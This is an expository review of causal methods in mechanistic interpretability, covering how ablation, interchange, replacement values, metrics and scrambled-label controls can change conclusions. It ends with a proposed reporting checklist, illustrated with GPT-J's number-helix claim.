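Ablation and interchange can disagree even when components do not interact. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves this for a simple model in which several components add contributions to a score whose sign determines the answer.

Suppose two components each contribute −1/2 on the base input, giving a score of −1. On the source input, each contributes +1, giving a score of 2. Deleting either contribution from the base leaves −1/2, so the answer stays the same. Replacing either contribution with its source value gives

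$$-\tfrac{1}{2} + 1 = +\tfrac{1}{2}$$

and the answer flips. Every single interchange flips the answer, and no single ablation does.

In general, let $\alpha_i(x)$ be the strength of component $i$ on input $x$, and $\beta_i$ the weight that the score gives it. The two interventions change the base input's score by

$$\text{interchange: } \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(x_{source}) - \alpha_i(x_{base})\big), \qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_{base})$$

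Interchange measures how much a component's contribution differs between the base and source inputs, while ablation measures how large it is on the base input. Either can be large while the other is small. Suppose a component contributes −3 on both inputs, and the rest of the network contributes 2 on the base and 5 on the source. Exchanging the component changes nothing, but deleting it raises the base score from −1 to 2 and flips the answer. An attention head that supplies a necessary constant signal but transfers no operation to another prompt would behave this way.

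The theorem relies on an idealised setting:

- Each component adds a fixed direction, multiplied by a strength that depends on the input.
- The score is a linear function of the sum, plus a constant, and there are only two possible answers.
- Deleting one contribution leaves all the others unchanged.

Ablation and interchange can disagree even under these assumptions, which exclude self-repair, so a disagreement between them is not by itself evidence of backup components. The assumptions also make the interaction zero. In the first example, exchanging a contribution changes the score by 1.5 in either direction, and the tests disagree only because ablation deletes the contribution instead of exchanging it.

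Khemais found a milder version of this disagreement in a small trained transformer. The network had to look up a key's value, and a marker indicated whether the query showed the key itself or a fixed substitute. Exchanging the output of the first-layer MLP between the two formats flipped the answer in 85% of 20 test pairs. Ablating the corresponding directions in the weights left 57% of answers correct. The MLP was clearly needed for many answers, but it would have looked less important from the ablation than from the interchange.

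Khemais tested 39 ablations of one or more components in five such networks. The idealised model also predicted the network's actual answer less often when the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

### What replaces the content

The same example shows how the replacement value can change a test's conclusion. The table gives the base input's score after the experimenter replaces one of its two contributions.

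| Replacement | New contribution | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1/2 | −1 | Original |
| Zero | 0 | −1/2 | Original |
| Mean of the two inputs | 1/4 | −1/4 | Original |
| Value resampled from the source | 1 | 1/2 | Flipped |

An experimenter could also optimise the value, for example by searching for the constant that does the least damage. Any constant between −1 and 1/2 preserves the answers to both inputs here, so this method would suggest that the network doesn't need the component's varying signal.

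Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that the mean of points spread evenly around a circle is the centre, which may be a state that no input ever produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses interchange for a similar reason, citing the argument that zeros and means take the model too far from activations that can occur. But using a resampled value also changes what the experiment measures. In the toy weekday network, "Tuesday" leads "Friday" by 19 logits on a Tuesday sentence. Moving the activation to the centre removes the day and reduces the lead to zero, while replacing it with a value from a Friday sentence supplies the wrong day and puts "Tuesday" 19 logits behind.

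A head's rank also depends on the source prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 5.5 in GPT-2, which helps detect the repeated name, ranked second by removal when the source sentence used three unrelated names. It fell outside the top 26 when the source only swapped the two names. This is probably because a sentence with swapped names still repeats a name, so the head's contribution changes little.

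Similar differences arise when an experimenter restores activations in a corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting prompts about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They added random noise to the landmark's tokens or replaced the landmark with another, then restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but when the landmark was replaced, the peak was a fifth to a half as high and barely stood out. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing, though their evidence for this is tentative.

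An edit can damage a network because of its size and location, whatever content it removes. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this in image classifiers by replacing a block's output with its mean, then applying the same change with its channels shuffled. In the smallest MambaVision model, mean ablation of a block reduced accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change reduced it by almost exactly as much. In DeiT-Small, another image model, the real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the comparison can detect content that matters. They tested whole blocks, but the same control would suit a subspace, because it matches both the size and the location of the edit.

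### How the metric changes the verdict

In the two-component example, ablating either component halves the score but doesn't change the answer. A researcher who counts flipped answers would call each component unnecessary, while one who measures the score would see that each contributes half of it.

Probabilities can also mislead because the same change in logit difference shifts them by different amounts depending on the starting point. With two possible answers, adding 2 to a logit difference of 0 raises the right answer's probability from 50% to 88%, but adding 2 to a difference of 4 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

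Zhang and Nanda found that the metric also affected which heads they detected in GPT-2's name circuit. When they used noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, they detected two of the four S-inhibition heads and none of the three name movers. With logit difference, they detected three S-inhibition heads and one name mover. Neither metric recovered the whole circuit, which the original researchers had found using path patching and manual inspection.

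A change in confidence can also look like a loss of content. In MambaVision, Kousar and Zia found that real ablations still differed slightly from shuffled ones in their effect on the log probability of the right class, but there was almost no difference in their effect on its rank. The ablations had mostly changed how confident the model was rather than which classes it favoured.

### Causes that hide each other

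Mueller uses an example from philosophy to explain why removing one component at a time can miss real causes. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it alone, so the bottle still breaks if one is removed. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle otherwise, they call it preemption. Backup heads are an example of preemption because they respond when the main heads are removed.

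A component that saturates can produce overdetermination in a network. Suppose it receives 4 from each of two sources and passes the sum through a logistic function. Its output is 0.9997 with both sources, 0.982 with one and 0.5 with none. Removing either source alone lowers the output by 0.018, while removing both lowers it by 0.5, about 14 times the sum of the two separate effects.

Path patching can reveal preemption but not overdetermination. Holding the backup heads at their original values stops them from compensating, so the main heads' contribution becomes visible. In the saturated component, neither source changes when the other is removed, so holding one fixed makes no difference. The experimenter has to remove both sources together.

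Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, where several causes usually add up instead. Kousar and Zia found suggestive evidence of it in image models. Removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the separate removals combined, far more than shuffled changes of the same size did. This shows that the blocks carry something important together, although later blocks could also have compensated for single removals.

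Removing one group of components can even reverse another group's effect. In GPT-2's name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit favoured the correct name while the circuit was intact and the wrong name once it was removed. Adding up the effects of single components ignores a possible interaction for every group of two or more, and ten components form 1,013 such groups.

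### Chains of effects that break

A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks, and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

Suppose B copies A and the network's output is $B - A$. Changing A changes B, and changing B alone changes the output, but changing A and letting the change spread through both routes leaves the output at zero. Path patching would find an effect through B and an equal and opposite effect along the direct route from A.

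Even without a second route, A can affect B and B can affect the output while A has no effect on the output. Suppose B holds two numbers, $(a, z)$, where $a$ comes from A and $z$ comes from elsewhere, and the output depends only on $z$. Exchanging A changes only $a$, whereas exchanging the whole of B also changes $z$, and therefore the output. Similarly, a curve at one layer may affect a later component whose other contents drive the behaviour. The experimenter therefore has to send the changed value along the whole path and measure the output.

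Mueller cites conditions under which such chains do hold: every route from A to the output passes through B, and A can set B to any value B can take. The example with $(a, z)$ meets the first condition but not the second, so finding a bottleneck is not enough. Mueller expects most chains between individual neurons or heads to fail these conditions.

Keeping only the components that affect the final output can leave out the steps that build a representation. In Pythia-70M, an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature for the next item in a sequence but did not show where that feature came from. Mueller instead searched for the components that affect the feature. The new circuit ran from detectors for single numbers, through detectors for lists of numbers, to detectors for increasing sequences. A path can therefore explain how a network builds a representation even if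 its earliest parts have little measurable effect on the answer.

### Combinations of results and what to test next

More than one explanation in a row can be true at once.

| Results | Explanations still open | Case | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation does harm, interchange transfers the answer and the path carries it | The network uses the shape, or only needs the points to differ | The toy weekday network | Rotate or rearrange the points and check the predicted answers |
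| Ablation does harm, but interchange does not transfer the answer | Later layers need a constant signal; the size of the edit does the damage; other components still hold the original answer | Quirke's attention heads | Ablate to the task's own mean; shuffle the edit; exchange several components together |
| Ablation does little, but interchange transfers the answer | Other components are enough without this one; the contribution is small but differs greatly between inputs; the exchange uses a dormant pathway | Khemais's two-component example | Ablate the components together; check whether the site's effect varies on ordinary inputs |
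| Exchanging a learned subspace works, but exchanging the whole state does not | A dormant pathway; signals that normally cancel; an effect inflated by training | The layer 8 MLP in GPT-2 | Look for ordinary inputs that change one signal alone; repeat with attention held fixed |
| Ablation does little, but the direct path has a large effect | Backups take over; counterweights stop opposing the signal | GPT-2's name movers | Weaken the signal gradually; ablate again with the suspected components frozen |
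| A probe reads the variable, but ablation does no harm | The behaviour doesn't use it; another copy remains; the causes are overdetermined | Phrase boundaries in BERT | Remove copies together; repeat the ablation on a behaviour known to need the variable |
| Each link has an effect, but the whole chain does not | The links involve different parts of the middle component; another route cancels the effect | The hiker and the boulder | Patch the whole path, then each alternative route |

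## What a report of a causal subspace claim should state

The same ablation or exchange can support different conclusions depending on the replacement value, the control and the metric, so readers can judge a claim only if the paper reports all three. Two position papers from 2026 audited how interpretability papers word and justify causal claims. Both found claims that were stronger than the stated evidence supported, but neither reliably measures how often this happens.

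### Wording that outruns the method

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and scored the method and wording of each. A score of 1 means an association, 2 means the effect of an intervention, and 3 means a counterfactual, which is a statement about what would have happened on a particular input if something had been different. Probing scores 1 and activation patching scores 2. For wording, "correlates with" scores 1, "mediates" scores 2, and "encodes" scores 3. A claim has a gap if its wording scores higher than its method.

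The study found a gap in 53.5% of claims (95% confidence interval about 44 to 63%). In 12.4% of claims the gap was two steps, as when a paper reports training a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" a variable. The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations with human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording. Individual models found gaps in 34% to 66% of claims.

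The rate depends heavily on how a coder reads ordinary verbs. The study scored hedged claims the same as unhedged ones, and the rate falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. The paper's checklist treats "X encodes Y" as an associational claim, so a probing study that uses the phrase would pass the checklist but still have a two-step gap in the audit. These results are good evidence that the field lacks a settled vocabulary, but they don't reliably show how many papers overclaim. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the rate to judge whether findings are trustworthy.

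One checklist asks authors to state what they measured, what kind of evidence the measurement provides, and what kind the claim needs. Authors should also list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the conditions they varied, and the models and inputs the claim covers.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a measured effect to establish a causal claim. They list three for activation patching: the tested components cover all the causal routes, the patch doesn't switch on a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour in question. A large patching effect doesn't show that any of these is true.

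One coder examined ten papers chosen to cover several methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None included a test that the coder judged could falsify the paper's assumptions, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five used a measure such as faithfulness or the size of an ablation effect as causal evidence without separately stating the conditions under which it supports a causal claim.

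Two coders then examined 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but they read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which were very unlikely to reveal a section in the main text. The earlier finding of zero in ten is more informative because it included searches of the main text. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed any assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance). Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation measure in place of an identification argument.

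They propose that a paper should:

1. say in the abstract whether its claim is causal;
2. name the strategy that supports the causal claim;
3. number its assumptions in the main text and give the evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how sensitive the result is to it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

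Both proposals are general enough to suit most methods, but they leave the choice of control to the researcher, and for a subspace claim that choice can determine the result.

### A control that changed the verdict

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asked whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question included a sentence saying a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made Llama-3.2-3B choose that option more often, by 63.8 percentage points, but fewer than 1% of the model's explanations mentioned the cue.

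The explanation could still depend on the cue without mentioning it. To test this, Eftekharizadeh fitted a vector for each option the cue could name, using the residual stream at the last token before the answer. The difference between two of these vectors gives a direction for changing the cue from one option to the other. On held-out questions, these directions predicted the change in activations with an $R^2$ of 0.95.

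The experiment then erased the activation's component along this direction and measured how far the prediction for the explanation's first token shifted towards its value under the other cue. Changing the cue itself counts as a 100% shift. Each control used three random draws.

| Direction erased | Effect | Size of edit relative to the cue direction's |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the cue | 0.28% | 1 |
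| Random, with the activations' covariance | −0.10 to −0.03% | About 1.9 |
| Fitted to scrambled cue labels | 0.17 to 0.22% | 0.83 to 1.04 |

The cue direction had a clearly larger effect than the random direction in all three draws, but directions fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect. Eftekharizadeh had required in advance that a control reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, so the claim failed.

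This verdict depends partly on the threshold. The cue direction had a larger effect than the scrambled one in all three draws, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of them. Readers need both the "failed" verdict and the comparison with a random direction to see that some of the effect remained, but only a little.

### Measuring the edits themselves

Edits along two unit-length directions can change an activation by very different amounts. Erasing a direction $v$ from an activation $h$ changes it by $|v \cdot h|$, while replacing its component along $v$ with that of $h_{source}$ changes it by $|v \cdot (h_{source} - h)|$. Eftekharizadeh measured these quantities for every direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the random direction removed almost twice as much as erasing the cue direction, so a larger edit can't explain why the cue direction had the larger effect.

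The one result that passed looked weaker after the audit. In Llama-3.2-1B, exchanging the cue direction had an effect of 0.047%, and the scrambled directions reproduced only 16 to 23% of it. But the scrambled edits were only about 37% as large. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, scrambled edits of equal size would reproduce very roughly 40 to 65% of the effect, which could fall on either side of the threshold.

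Matching the sizes can itself distort the comparison, though. The activation should differ more between two inputs along a direction that captures a variable than along one that doesn't, so exchanging it should make a larger edit. Enlarging the control's edit also moves the activation past the source input's value. It is better to report both the exchange at its natural size and the control scaled to match.

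### What scrambling leaves in place

A scrambled-label control assumes that scrambling removes the variable from the fitted direction, which isn't always true. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of controls for activation steering, notes that such a direction can stay aligned with the real one. It builds the control by giving the difference $d_i$ between each pair of activations a random sign $\epsilon_i$ and averaging:

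$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i d_i$$

If every pair differs by exactly the same vector $d$, the average is a multiple of $d$. Unless the average is zero, scaling it to length one gives a unit vector along $d$ or $-d$. Erasing either direction is the same edit, so the control reproduces the whole effect even if the network uses $d$.

Eftekharizadeh's cue could name up to seven options, which makes the problem milder. The differences between seven vectors span at most six dimensions, and in these models those dimensions account for about 95% of the variation between paired activations. Directions fitted to scrambled labels are combinations of the same paired differences, so they should lie mostly in those six dimensions. The edit sizes in Llama-3.2-1B are consistent with this, since the scrambled directions captured about 37% as much of the difference between cues as the real one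 did. A random direction within a six-dimensional space would typically capture about a third, and one in the model's full 2,048 dimensions only about 2%.

The scrambled control probably tested whether the effect was specific to one pair of options, not whether the cue's subspace mattered at all. A paper that uses such a control should report the cosine similarity between the real and scrambled directions, or the overlap between the two subspaces.

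For a manifold, how the experimenter scrambles the labels also determines which claim the control tests. Suppose the weekday plane comes from applying PCA to the seven average activations. Renaming the days consistently, so that every Monday becomes a Thursday and so on, leaves the seven averages unchanged, so PCA gives the same plane. This control can test whether the order of the days matters, but not whether the plane does. Assigning a random day to each sentence is a better control for the plane because it mixes the days within each average. Even then, PCA may recover much of the same plane if the weekday is the largest source of variation in the activations.

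### When a test fails

Eftekharizadeh reports a failed test as "not established", meaning that this intervention, at this site and strength and on this measure, did not provide the evidence. The explanation might still depend on the cue through another subspace, several token positions at once or a nonlinear code.

Passing the test isn't conclusive either. Changing the cue changed which option the expert named, but the answer being explained stayed the same, so whether the expert agreed with that answer also changed. The change in agreement alone could produce an effect.

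### A reporting list

These studies and the earlier cases suggest eight things that a paper claiming a causal subspace or manifold should report.

1. The exact claim and behaviour. This includes the model and the inputs, and whether the claim is about readability, effect, shape or use.
2. How the researchers chose the site and the subspace, and on which data. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.18% on the data used to check the design, with an interval above zero. On the test data it was −0.06%, with an interval that included zero. If researchers search many layers for the largest effect, they should give the controls the same search.
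3. The replacement value and the size of the edit. A mean needs a description of the inputs behind it, and an ablation needs a refit check to see whether the variable is still readable.
4. The effect size, with its uncertainty. The paper should give the units, the number of input pairs and how often the answer itself changed. A coarse measure can hide an effect: when Eftekharizadeh scored whole generated explanations in Llama-3.2-3B, about 99% of the measured effects were exactly zero.
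5. Comparisons with random subspaces, scrambled labels and the whole state. A single random direction is not enough. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one such direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. For a trained subspace, the three-step check against whole-state patching also belongs here.
6. Damage to other behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared its steering vectors with random ones that disturbed predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. This is a stricter control than matching the length of the vectors.
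7. Path evidence, or a statement that there is none. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) shows why the unit of the test matters. Keeping only selected connections is stricter than keeping every output of a selected component, which lets information through connections that the proposed circuit leaves out.
8. The alternatives still open. The table of result combinations suggests some of these. The methodological guide *Causal Evidence* adds that an intervention can't distinguish a component that computes a variable from one that only passes it on.

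### The list filled in for GPT-J's number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark's claim that GPT-J adds numbers using a helix is a useful example because they ran several of these comparisons. The last column lists evidence that would strengthen the claim.

| Item | Evidence for the helix | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and behaviour | GPT-J adds two numbers from 0 to 99 by combining their helices | Separate claims for the helix's effect, its shape and the addition method |
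| Site and subspace | First number's token, at the best layer; nine terms fitted by regression; a helix fitted to 80% of the numbers works on the rest | Choosing the layer on different prompts from those used to measure the effect |
| Replacement value | The formula's activation for another number | The size of this edit and of each control's edit |
| Effect | The new answer's logit rises by 7.21, averaged over 100 pairs | An interval across pairs, and the share of answers that change |
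| Comparisons | Real activation 8.34; nine principal components 6.13; polynomial 3.09; helix with shuffled numbers, no effect | Ablation of other nine-dimensional subspaces |
| Other behaviour | The helix has weaker effects than PCA on three of five other numerical tasks | The effect of the edits on unrelated text |
| Path | Fitted helices in the main attention heads, some limited to a direct route to the logits, keep almost 80% of the heads' effect | The same restriction on the MLPs that build the sum |
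| Open alternatives | The MLPs could combine the two numbers without adding angles | Rotating one input circle and checking for the predicted rotation in the sum |

The entry on other behaviour measures how far the helix transfers to new tasks, which is not the same as off-target damage.

A claim that stays within this evidence might read: "On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, replacing GPT-J's activation at the first number with a fitted nine-term helix raises the new answer's logit 86% as much as the real activation does. Path experiments support a role for helices in the attention heads. These results do not establish whether the MLPs add the numbers by rotating the helices."

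### Cost, exploration and practical control

A full set of controls can take a lot of compute. A scrambled-label control for a regression needs only a new fit, but 20 such controls for DAS need 20 more training runs. Some requirements may also be impossible to meet. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, partly because networks have redundant pathways.

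This is a good argument against making publication depend on passing every test, but a weaker one against the reporting list, because stating that there is no path evidence takes only a sentence. The resource-intensive controls matter most when a paper claims that the network uses a structure. If running them isn't feasible, the paper can make a weaker claim.

Strict rules could also discourage exploration. Gurnee and colleagues found the character-count curve only after failing to find a single direction, and a protocol fixed at the start might have stopped them there. Eftekharizadeh left room for exploration by revising the method freely on development data and freezing it only before the final test. The first version used one direction for all cues and failed because the cue could name several options. The published method replaced it before any test data came in.

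Some researchers also think it is often unnecessary to know how a network normally works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. The team judges its methods by "proxy tasks", which give empirical feedback on progress towards a larger goal. If a steering vector reliably reduces an unwanted behaviour, it may not matter whether the model uses that direction on ordinary inputs.

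Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would work on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoder features that stopped working when the inputs changed. This is a real risk, but researchers can also test for it directly by trying the method on new inputs. Knowing the mechanism is most valuable when they can't test the conditions they care about, for example because these are rare or don't exist yet.

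Some uses therefore need only part of the list. *How Far Can You Steer?* found an average gain of 0.124 in the intended behaviour, compared with almost none for random vectors, vectors fitted to shuffled labels, or random vectors that did as much damage elsewhere. It concludes that the effect is specific to the learned direction, but not that the direction is the model's unique representation of the behaviour. Someone who wants to control the model under similar conditions does not need evidence of uniqueness or path evidence, but does need to know the size of the effect, the damage to other behaviour and the range of inputs tested.
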